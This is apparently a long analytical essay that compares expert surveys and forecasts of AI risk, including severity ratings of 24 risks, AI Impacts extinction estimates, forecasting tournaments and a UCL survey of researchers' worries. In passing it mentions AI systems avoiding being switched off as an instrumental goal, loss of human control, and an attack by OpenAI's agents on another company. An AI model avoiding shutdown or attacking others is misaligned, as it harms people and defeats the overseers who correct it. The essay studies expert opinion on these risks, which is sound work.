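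The panel gave dangerous capabilities and false information nearly the same mean severity, 3.49 and 3.44, but put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. Both measures come from the same answers. Without the points on the catastrophic level, the remaining points average about 3.1 for dangerous capabilities and 3.2 for false information. The panel therefore expects false information to do slightly more harm when neither risk ends in catastrophe, which nearly makes up for its smaller chance of catastrophe.

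Misalignment shows the same effect. Experts gave it a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, but its mean severity is no higher and it is not in the top five. A risk that will probably do little harm but might be disastrous gets a middling average. One panelist said their own answers on misalignment would have been more polarized if they had expected a single superintelligence, which would be either aligned or catastrophic. They instead expected many narrow systems, each causing smaller problems.

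Even the ranking of risks by their chance of catastrophe is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. The intervals for the top four risks overlap so heavily that the gap of half a percentage point between dangerous capabilities and weapons is not meaningful.

A third ranking comes from asking every panelist, whatever their field, to choose from all 24 risks up to three that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), then disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth at 21.6% with the loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer agree on basic facts. Competitive dynamics, which ties for first on severity, is not in the top five. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came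 eighth, although it is 20th by severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick vivid risks outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The comments support the second explanation. One panelist chose overreliance over privacy breaches because they thought overreliance develops gradually and is hard to reverse, while governments and companies would probably get privacy breaches under control. Another chose the loss of human autonomy partly because they expected it to be neglected. If a risk is hard to reverse or likely to be neglected, that is a reason to act on it sooner, but a rating of only the damage done by 2030 doesn't include it. Different people also answered the two questions, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with how they weighed the risks.

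### Why the study does not measure extinction

The catastrophic level, scored as 5, covers every outcome from a million deaths or a $100 billion loss up to the end of humanity, so very different harms get the same score. One panelist observed that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the damage would count as catastrophic, even in a future where most people flourish. Another, writing about misalignment, imagined an AI system with laboratory access creating a virus that kills everyone.

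Two panelists could both put 15 points on "catastrophic" for misalignment, even if one expects some ruinously expensive software failures and considers extinction by 2030 impossible, while the other means half of those points for extinction. From such answers we can conclude only that the panel's average estimate of the chance of extinction through misalignment by 2030 is between zero and about 17%.

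The ceiling also makes extinction risk hard to see in the averages. If a panelist becomes convinced that a risk has a 1% chance of killing everyone by 2030, they move at most one percentage point of probability from negligible to catastrophic. This raises the risk's mean severity by 0.04, which is less than the 0.05 gap between first and fifth place. Yet a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. A 1% chance of a $100 billion loss would affect the score just as much.

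A sixth level for extinction or a separate question about it would have helped. But the team had reasons to keep the survey short, since panelists already had to rate 24 risks in two scenarios and then judge who was vulnerable and who was responsible. The team rejected a horizon of 10 or 15 years because it would have added a lot of uncertainty without making the answers much more useful. Like the World Economic Forum's poll, the study therefore leaves out fears about later decades.

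AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer, fits the scale even worse, because none of the ten kinds of harm includes harm to an AI. One panelist thought the risk would almost certainly cause no harm, but that in the one case in a million where it did, the suffering might far exceed that of all factory farming. The team left AI welfare out of its charts and warns readers not to conclude from the risk's low rating that it is unimportant.

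### Objections and replies

The levels may not match across different kinds of harm. For instance, election interference counts as minor, while a $2 million loss counts as substantial. Saeri and colleagues concede that locked-in authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They reply that comparing such different harms requires some common scale. They adapted the best one they could find and tried it out on six experts, and they say a separate Delphi study could improve it. This is a fair reason to try a common scale, but panelists had to score each risk by the highest level any of its harms reached. A risk's score can therefore depend on whichever kind of harm most easily reaches a high level, which for many risks is financial loss.

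The trial run shows the problem with rating many risks on one scale. The team first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some existing damage, such as that from cybercrime, already exceeds $10 billion a year. This left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, as a panelist complained. The higher threshold may also fail to exclude existing damage. Comments on both scams and cyberattacks treat $20 billion a year as the threshold, presumably because five such years add up to $100 billion, and claim that AI-related losses already exceed it. Anyone who puts points on "catastrophic" for this reason is reporting a present harm.

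It is also suspicious that all 24 risks score so high. A reader of *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a post announcing the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If not, AI may have become associated with dangers that already existed. A panelist raised a similar difficulty about statistical estimates of kidney function, some of which work badly for certain patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. Those deaths could be compared with a world of perfect tests, or with one where the same patients can't afford the alternative. The team's instructions don't specify which comparison to use, so one person may have counted all the damage that involves AI and another only the damage AI adds.

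Averaging can also raise the figures. If nine panelists give a risk a 1% chance of catastrophe and the tenth gives it 50%, the mean is 5.9%, which is above the 5% line even though nine of the ten think catastrophe very unlikely. The team describes its percentages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and warns that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% mark.

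Some of the 24 figures surely cover the same catastrophe. Suppose a company rushes out a model without proper tests, no regulator stops it, and a terrorist uses it to make a pathogen. A panelist could count this under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, a member of the core team, calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". For much the same reason, one panelist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe.

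This overlap makes it a mistake to add the figures up. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they all led to the same disaster, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one from the 18 figures because the outcomes are probably correlated.

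The ranking also depends on which experts took part. Of the 826 people the team can trace through direct invitations and nominations, 20% completed the survey. Other respondents volunteered. The team accepts that volunteers may be unusually worried about AI risk, and that specialists may worry most about their own subject. It chose specialists anyway because distinguishing among 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. The ranking would stay the same if everyone exaggerated equally, but each risk had its own group of raters, so an especially worried group could raise its risk in the ranking. Environmental harm, with 34 raters, is the most exposed to this.

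Forecasters in tournaments such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have given far lower estimates, putting the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. The authors respond that the tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, while their own study defined it as one million deaths or a large enough financial loss. That could explain much of the gap, but nobody has asked both groups the same question to find out how much. The authors also cite a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, about AI causing a thousand deaths or a $200 billion loss, and describe their panel's figures as broadly consistent with such forecasts "within an order of magnitude".

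MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks for managing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. An order-of-magnitude error in the panel's estimates could weaken that conclusion. If the figures were ten times too high, even dangerous capabilities would have only about a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator might well find a 2% chance of a million deaths intolerable but accept the same chance of a $100 billion loss, and the panel's answers don't distinguish between the two.

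## What probability do researchers and forecasters give to extinction?

Saeri and colleagues' panel gave no separate figure for extinction. Katja Grace has asked AI researchers about it more directly in a series of surveys for AI Impacts, a research group. The median estimate has always been at least 5%, though individual answers range from zero to 100%. Forecasters with good records on other subjects have given far lower figures, and people who work on AI safety have given much higher ones.

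### The AI Impacts surveys

For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to contact everyone who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They reached about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply.

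The team gave each respondent one of three extinction questions at random. The general question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so it measures something closer to existential risk than to extinction alone. The second question was how likely people's inability to control advanced AI is to cause the same outcome, and the third added a limit of 100 years.

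Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They had to assume that such machines will exist one day and divide a 100% probability among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| 2023 question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
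|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss-of-control wording | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Hundred-year wording | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" effects of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the answers to the general wording and found that the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%.

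The median for the loss-of-control question is twice as high as the median for the general question, although it should be lower. Extinction caused by an inability to control AI is also extinction caused by AI advances, so the loss-of-control wording covers only some of the cases that the general wording covers. Different people answered the two questions, but chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap because the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. Perhaps an outcome seems more likely once somebody has suggested how it could happen.

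The first survey, in 2016, included only the broader question. Its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was also 5%, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

### Did the estimates rise in 2024?

Grace's team ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team invited 19,874 people and got 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

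On the general wording, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median a long way. If 52 of 100 researchers say 5% and 48 say 10%, the median is 5%. If three then switch from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, though the mean barely moves.

The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. These are consistent with the pooled answers to all three wordings of the question. Portfolio reports that 51% of the 1,489 researchers in that pool gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. If Hanania's figures are pooled, comparing them with the 2023 median for the general wording alone would be wrong. It is fairer to compare the pooled means, which are 16.6% for 2023, weighted by the number of respondents, and 18.2% for 2024.

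There was probably a small rise, which may partly reflect who was publishing, since the team drew up a new list of authors for each edition. Before that, the trend was flat or downward, depending on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for the general wording went from 15.7% to 16.2%, while the mean for "extremely bad" effects fell from 14% to 9%.

The 2024 answers were also 21 months old when they were published. They predate the attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, so they don't show whether it changed researchers' minds. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers publish less and less in the venues where Grace's team finds researchers to survey.

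### What the same researchers worry about

In a separate part of the survey, 1,345 researchers in 2023 rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The table gives the share who chose "substantial" or "extreme", with the 2024 figures beside them.

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
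| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% | 69–72% |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | Outside the top five | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | Outside the top five | 43% |

Half of the 2024 respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance, but fewer than half thought an AI with badly set goals deserved substantial concern. Misinformation ranked first as a concern, followed by authoritarian control and inequality, with loss of control well behind. One would expect nearly the opposite order from people who multiplied probability by damage.

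The time limit may explain some of this, because the concern ratings cover only the next thirty years, while the general extinction question has no deadline. In 2024 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, so many of them must expect it near the end of that period or later. Grace and colleagues also point out that the ratings don't show whether a scenario seemed concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. The list also doesn't cleanly separate present harms from existential risk. Someone who thinks an engineered virus is the most likely cause of human extinction would express that fear under "dangerous groups", which is near the top.

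A small poll in October 2026 produced a similar ranking. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and most saw the main dangers in how people use AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years.

In Grace's surveys, 70% of respondents in 2023 and 72% in 2024 wanted society to put more effort into AI safety research. Some of the 2023 respondents saw a version of the question that included work on bias among its examples of safety research, and this made no significant difference to the answers. A majority also called the alignment problem very important or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. In 2024, 34% said faster progress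 would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% said slower progress would.

### Forecasters against specialists

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were specialists in particular threats and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. They estimated the chance that various dangers would cause human extinction by 2100, or a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

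| Median forecast for 2100 | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |

The campaign group PauseAI cites the specialists' 3% and 12% alongside estimates by well-known individuals. The two groups' estimates of extinction from AI differ by a factor of eight, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. Individual forecasts varied far more, from around one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

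Superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely to kill everyone. Specialists ranked AI first for both outcomes. The superforecasters' rankings are consistent if an AI catastrophe is more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Dividing their median for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests that they expected nearly one in five AI catastrophes to end that way, compared with one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. This is only a rough calculation, because a ratio of medians may not match any forecaster's actual view.

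The Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts and forecasters. In late spring 2026 it asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Bloomberg's answer to whether AI will kill everyone was "probably not", though it found the odds worryingly high. The Institute's question bears only indirectly on extinction, because a catastrophe could meet its threshold and leave more than seven billion people alive.

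The panel also forecasts harms that few people would call extinction risks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Because of that condition, the figure is not directly comparable with the tournament's.

### Safety leaders and insiders

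The highest figures come from people who choose to work on the risk or speak about it. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a poll before a summit on the subject. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Few people would spend their careers on a danger they thought negligible, so a high median is expected in this group. It could also be high because they know the arguments best, and the poll results don't show which explanation is right.

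Interest alone may have a similar effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5% before it began, on a question nearly identical to Grace's general wording. The organizers added a note about "unimpeded" AI development, offered ranges instead of a blank for a number, and asked the question two years after Grace's survey, but the main difference is probably that the audience had chosen to attend.

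In September 2026 several prominent researchers gave personal estimates outside of any survey. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance "doesn't seem unreasonable", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation began the round of warnings, gave a date but no percentage. Paul Christiano told readers there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers reported, but also gave no number.

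*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because of that condition, Williams's overall estimate could be much lower than 70%. If he thought there was an 80% chance of regulation strict enough to remove the danger, for example, it would be 14%, not far from Hubinger's.

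Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, interviewed Irving and eleven other current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave a probability of at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits its sample is unrepresentative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and most of those who agreed to talk had something to say.

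### Why the answers are so far apart

The estimates vary partly because the questions covered different outcomes. The tournament asked only about extinction, while Grace and the summit's organizers also included disempowerment that people survive. One forecaster in a related 2023 exercise put the chance of extinction below 5% but the chance of "doom" more broadly at 20% to 30%, so he could have been counted among the skeptics or the worried, depending on the question.

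Small changes in phrasing can affect forecasts even when the outcome is almost the same. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. In 2023, the forecasts for an even chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and in 2024 the gap was still 56 years. Respondents whose forecasts can be moved by decades through phrasing may not have a settled probability of extinction.

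The format of the answer may matter even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the tournament's organizers in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. The estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included examples of low-probability events and their odds. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Without such examples, people who think an event is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because those are the smallest numbers that come to mind.

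Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are less vulnerable to this because they work with numbers. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI's risks tended to give higher estimates, which suggests that a few examples wouldn't radically lower the figures. I doubt the second point settles much, because thinking about AI doesn't give anyone practice in telling one in a thousand from one in a million.

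Careless reporting can add to the confusion. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report on its panel after a reader complained. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say AI progress by 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, and the report had presented this as a 23% probability. An expert who is sure that only 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" would put the probability that most of them choose it at about zero.

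In Grace's survey, limiting the question to 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Most respondents who expect a disaster presumably expect it within a century. Shorter limits should lower the estimates much more, since hardly anyone would give the same probability for three years as for a hundred.

Estimates range from 0.38% among superforecasters to 25% among safety leaders, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on who is asked, though the questions differed too. One reason may be how familiar respondents are with the arguments. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried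 experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. A single survey of this size can't show whether reading the arguments makes people worry or worried people read more about them.

### Do the questions presuppose the threat?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in Grace's survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear an AI catastrophe. Some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, complaining that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

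Dietterich is right about the assumption, but it can't explain the main results. Only the broader question about long-run effects requires respondents to make it, and that question produced the lowest mean of the four, 9%. The three questions about extinction or disempowerment refer to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", so a researcher who thinks high-level machine intelligence is impossible can still answer zero.

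Van Erven's complaint applies to the general and hundred-year wordings, which name no mechanism. The loss-of-control wording names a vague one, and its median was higher. A more detailed mechanism might lower the median, because respondents would have to multiply the probabilities of several steps, and the product might be smaller than their first guess.

Grace's published replies mostly address the suspicion that worried people dominate the sample. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have left in protest. Her best evidence is that researchers who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else.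 Activists therefore can't have produced the headline figure.

That reply answers the charge of a biased sample but is weaker against the charge of leading questions. Someone who has hardly thought about a subject might write 5% just to mean "unlikely". The two groups may agree because concern is widespread or because 5% is a convenient answer.

Grace called the "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" more telling than the exact percentage, according to Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. She wanted partly to test the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and the survey refutes it. It is harder to establish that most researchers see a more than minuscule risk, because that depends on whether those who answered 5% meant a risk well above one in a million.

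### What a median can tell a policymaker

The median researcher gives a 10% chance, but most researchers don't think the chance is roughly 10%. Language models' answers are closer together. Kauk put Grace's general question to 241 models and found a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. He doubts that these are independent judgments, since the models have probably learned from published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts or surveys. A minister who consults several models may therefore get the impression of a consensus that researchers don't share.

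Very different sets of opinions can have the same median. The median is 10% if a hundred researchers all say 10%, but also if 49 say zero, 49 say 70% and two say 10%, in which case nearly all of them think 10% is badly wrong. The real distribution is closer to this second case than a reader would expect from the median alone. Hanania concludes from it that the field "can't agree on anything", which leaves outsiders without the consensus they would normally defer to.

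The quartiles are more useful than the median because a minister can use them to estimate what share of researchers put the risk above her own threshold for acting, without deciding which researcher is right. By Hanania's figures, about three-quarters of the researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. One of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response, which is to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude.

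If she wants an expected loss instead, the mean is the better figure, provided she treats every respondent as equally likely to be right. Multiplying the 2024 mean of 18% by eight billion people gives about 1.4 billion lives, compared with 800 million for the median. Both figures overstate the expected deaths, because the probabilities include futures in which people survive but are disempowered. The mean also depends heavily on the quarter of respondents who gave 25% or more, so her estimate would fall sharply if those researchers turned out to be unreliable.

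The minister cannot treat any of these figures as an estimate of the risk if she does nothing. Grace did not ask respondents to assume any particular policy, so a researcher may have answered 2% because he expects governments to restrict dangerous systems in time. Another of Hanania's readers made this point about forecasts of AI disasters in general. If the minister decides not to regulate because the estimate is only 2%, the risk may be higher than the researcher estimated.

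## Why do so few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry?

Grace asked her respondents to estimate the probability of extinction. A team at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only about 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The results seem to conflict mostly because the questions were different, but the way the UCL team sorted the answers also matters.

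### What researchers wrote

To find respondents for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) took 43,325 papers on AI and related subjects, dated January 2020 to February 2024, from a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They emailed 99,516 of the 165,226 authors, chosen at random, and ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They kept 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer in the text box.

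The table gives the leading categories and the others that matter for extinction.

| Category | Share of answers | What the team put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human work |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
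| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes |
| Privacy | 4.0% | Exposure or exploitation of private information |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values or under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
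| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning |

Existential risk came 16th in the full list of concerns, behind hype. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Some answers directly support this inference. One respondent in the malicious-use category wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and went on to blame the people who deploy much less intelligent systems for their own benefit.

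Many other answers were too short to interpret. Karanam, the team's main coder, read the thousands of answers and reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who worried about misuse gave a specific example. Someone who wrote only "misuse" might have been thinking of students cheating in exams or of a terrorist designing a virus that kills everyone.

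### How the sorting affects the figure

The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. A trial on a tenth of the answers produced 65 categories, which the team later cut to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories, and the published shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer went into about 1.4. Somebody who wrote about both human extinction and unemployment would count towards both. The 3.4% figure for existential risk may therefore slightly overstate the share of people who worried about it most.

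Splitting related fears into separate categories has the opposite effect. Four other categories are close to existential risk: alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety, and disempowerment. Together, the five account for at most 12.0% of answers, if no answer was counted in more than one of them. The combined share could be as low as 4.0% if the categories overlapped as much as the three-category limit allows. Karanam writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

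Not all of those answers concern extinction. The team's example for alignment is a worry about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not serve our interests, which could apply to AI used in a hospital or a bank. The example for advanced AI, "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), barely expresses a worry. The disempowerment category comes closest to extinction, because Grace's question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Even the existential-risk category includes catastrophes that most people would survive.

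At 12.0%, the merged category would overtake malicious use and rank first. But a fair comparison would also merge related categories of other harms. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Jobs, inequality, lost skills and lost creativity add up to as much as 14.2%. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how finely the coder divides each subject, and the team reports no test of how often two people sorting the same answers would agree. Still, under any reasonable merging of the categories, only a small minority name existential risk as their main worry.

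### How 3% fits with a median of 5% or 10%

Grace's median probability of extinction and the share of researchers who name extinction in UCL's survey can't be worked out from each other. Suppose a hundred researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5% and are certain that AI will spread misinformation. All of them could write "misinformation" in UCL's box, in which case Grace would report a median of 5% for extinction and the UCL team would report that nobody named it. If instead three of the hundred put the chance at 90% and the rest put it at zero, Grace's median would be zero, while UCL's figure could be 3%.

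The UCL survey shows the same effect for misinformation. When respondents could tick several items on a list of possible negative effects, 77% ticked misinformation, according to Tech Brew (2025), but 8.8% named it when answering in their own words. It would be wrong to conclude that over 90% of researchers think misinformation is unlikely or unimportant, and equally wrong to draw that conclusion about extinction from the 3.4% who named it.

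As Grace's concern ratings also suggest, people don't usually choose their worries by multiplying probability by damage. They may worry about something they expect soon, or something that affects their own work. One respondent wrote, "I may become lazy and lose some parts of my skills". That is a reasonable answer to a question about worries, but few people would give it if asked for the worst thing AI could do.

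Doubts about AGI explain some of the low figure, but probably not most of it. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), and much less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%). Yet the great majority of those who agreed named something else. They were also more likely than those who disagreed to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so people who expect very powerful AI are often enthusiastic about it.

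The Cybernews poll of October 2026 asked 103 researchers about both the likelihood of an AI-caused catastrophe this century and the biggest risk of the next ten years. More than four in ten gave such a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. As the biggest risk, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose structural effects such as economic disruption and concentrated power, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI. So at least a fifth of the sample gave catastrophe a 10% chance or more but named something other than misalignment as the biggest risk.

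The two answers are consistent because the first question covered a century and the second covered ten years. The examples of misuse also included biological weapons, which could themselves cause the catastrophe.

The UCL result supports only the claim that few researchers in mid-2024 thought first of existential risk when asked for their main worry. Karanam goes further in her title, where she asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers "Our survey suggests not". The team can't know this, because it invited each person to name one worry, and people may have had others. O'Donovan and colleagues write that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks, but they did not ask the 3,718 researchers which risk should get more money or attention.

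The answers to Grace's question support a different, narrow claim, that the typical researcher gives a figure of several percent when asked for one. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking such questions assumes researchers have special knowledge of the future and obscures how uncertain they are.

A survey by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet gives that objection some support. The newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. AI Impacts points out that hardly anyone skipped the extinction questions in Grace's 2023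 survey. Some of her respondents may also have thought that nobody knows enough to estimate the risk, but given a number anyway.

### Who answered, and when

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts every invited author who began the survey. Of the 7,595 who began, 5,318 finished, and the team analyzed responses from 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. Only 3.7% wrote in the box.

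AI Impacts, whose survey O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL criticize, says the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own. It also complains that the UCL team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. The team says it kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which presumably explains the exclusions. Unlike AI Impacts, the UCL team did not pay participants.

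With 3,718 answers, the 3.4% figure has a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points. A larger error could arise if the people who replied differ from those who didn't, and the direction of that bias is unknown. People who fear extinction might welcome a chance to say so, or they might ignore a university survey about values and public opinion. If they were only half as likely as others to reply, the true share would be about 6.6%, and more than nine in ten researchers would still name something else.

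The sample is also broader than Grace's, because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its use. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and the team offered the survey only in English. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry. But industry here covers firms of every kind, so the result is weak evidence about staff at companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

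In 2025, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a similar survey of 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8%. They grouped the scientists by their patterns of answers about risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group (40.9%) was "ambivalent", meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8% were ambiguous, 20.6% positive, 9.5% skeptical and 0.2% indifferent.

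These groups make it less surprising that a researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and keep working on AI. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, which someone can believe while still thinking the risks are high. But "high risks" could mean unemployment or extinction, so the groups don't show which risk worried scientists most. Bao and her colleagues called for more open-ended questions, like those the UCL team had asked.

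The UCL answers are also old, dating from summer 2024. The team first published results from them in March 2025, in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and used the same answers in the paper of March 2026. Respondents had seen none of the advances of 2025 and 2026. In early November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a sharp rise in alarm among safety researchers that autumn, but notes that these researchers remain a small group.

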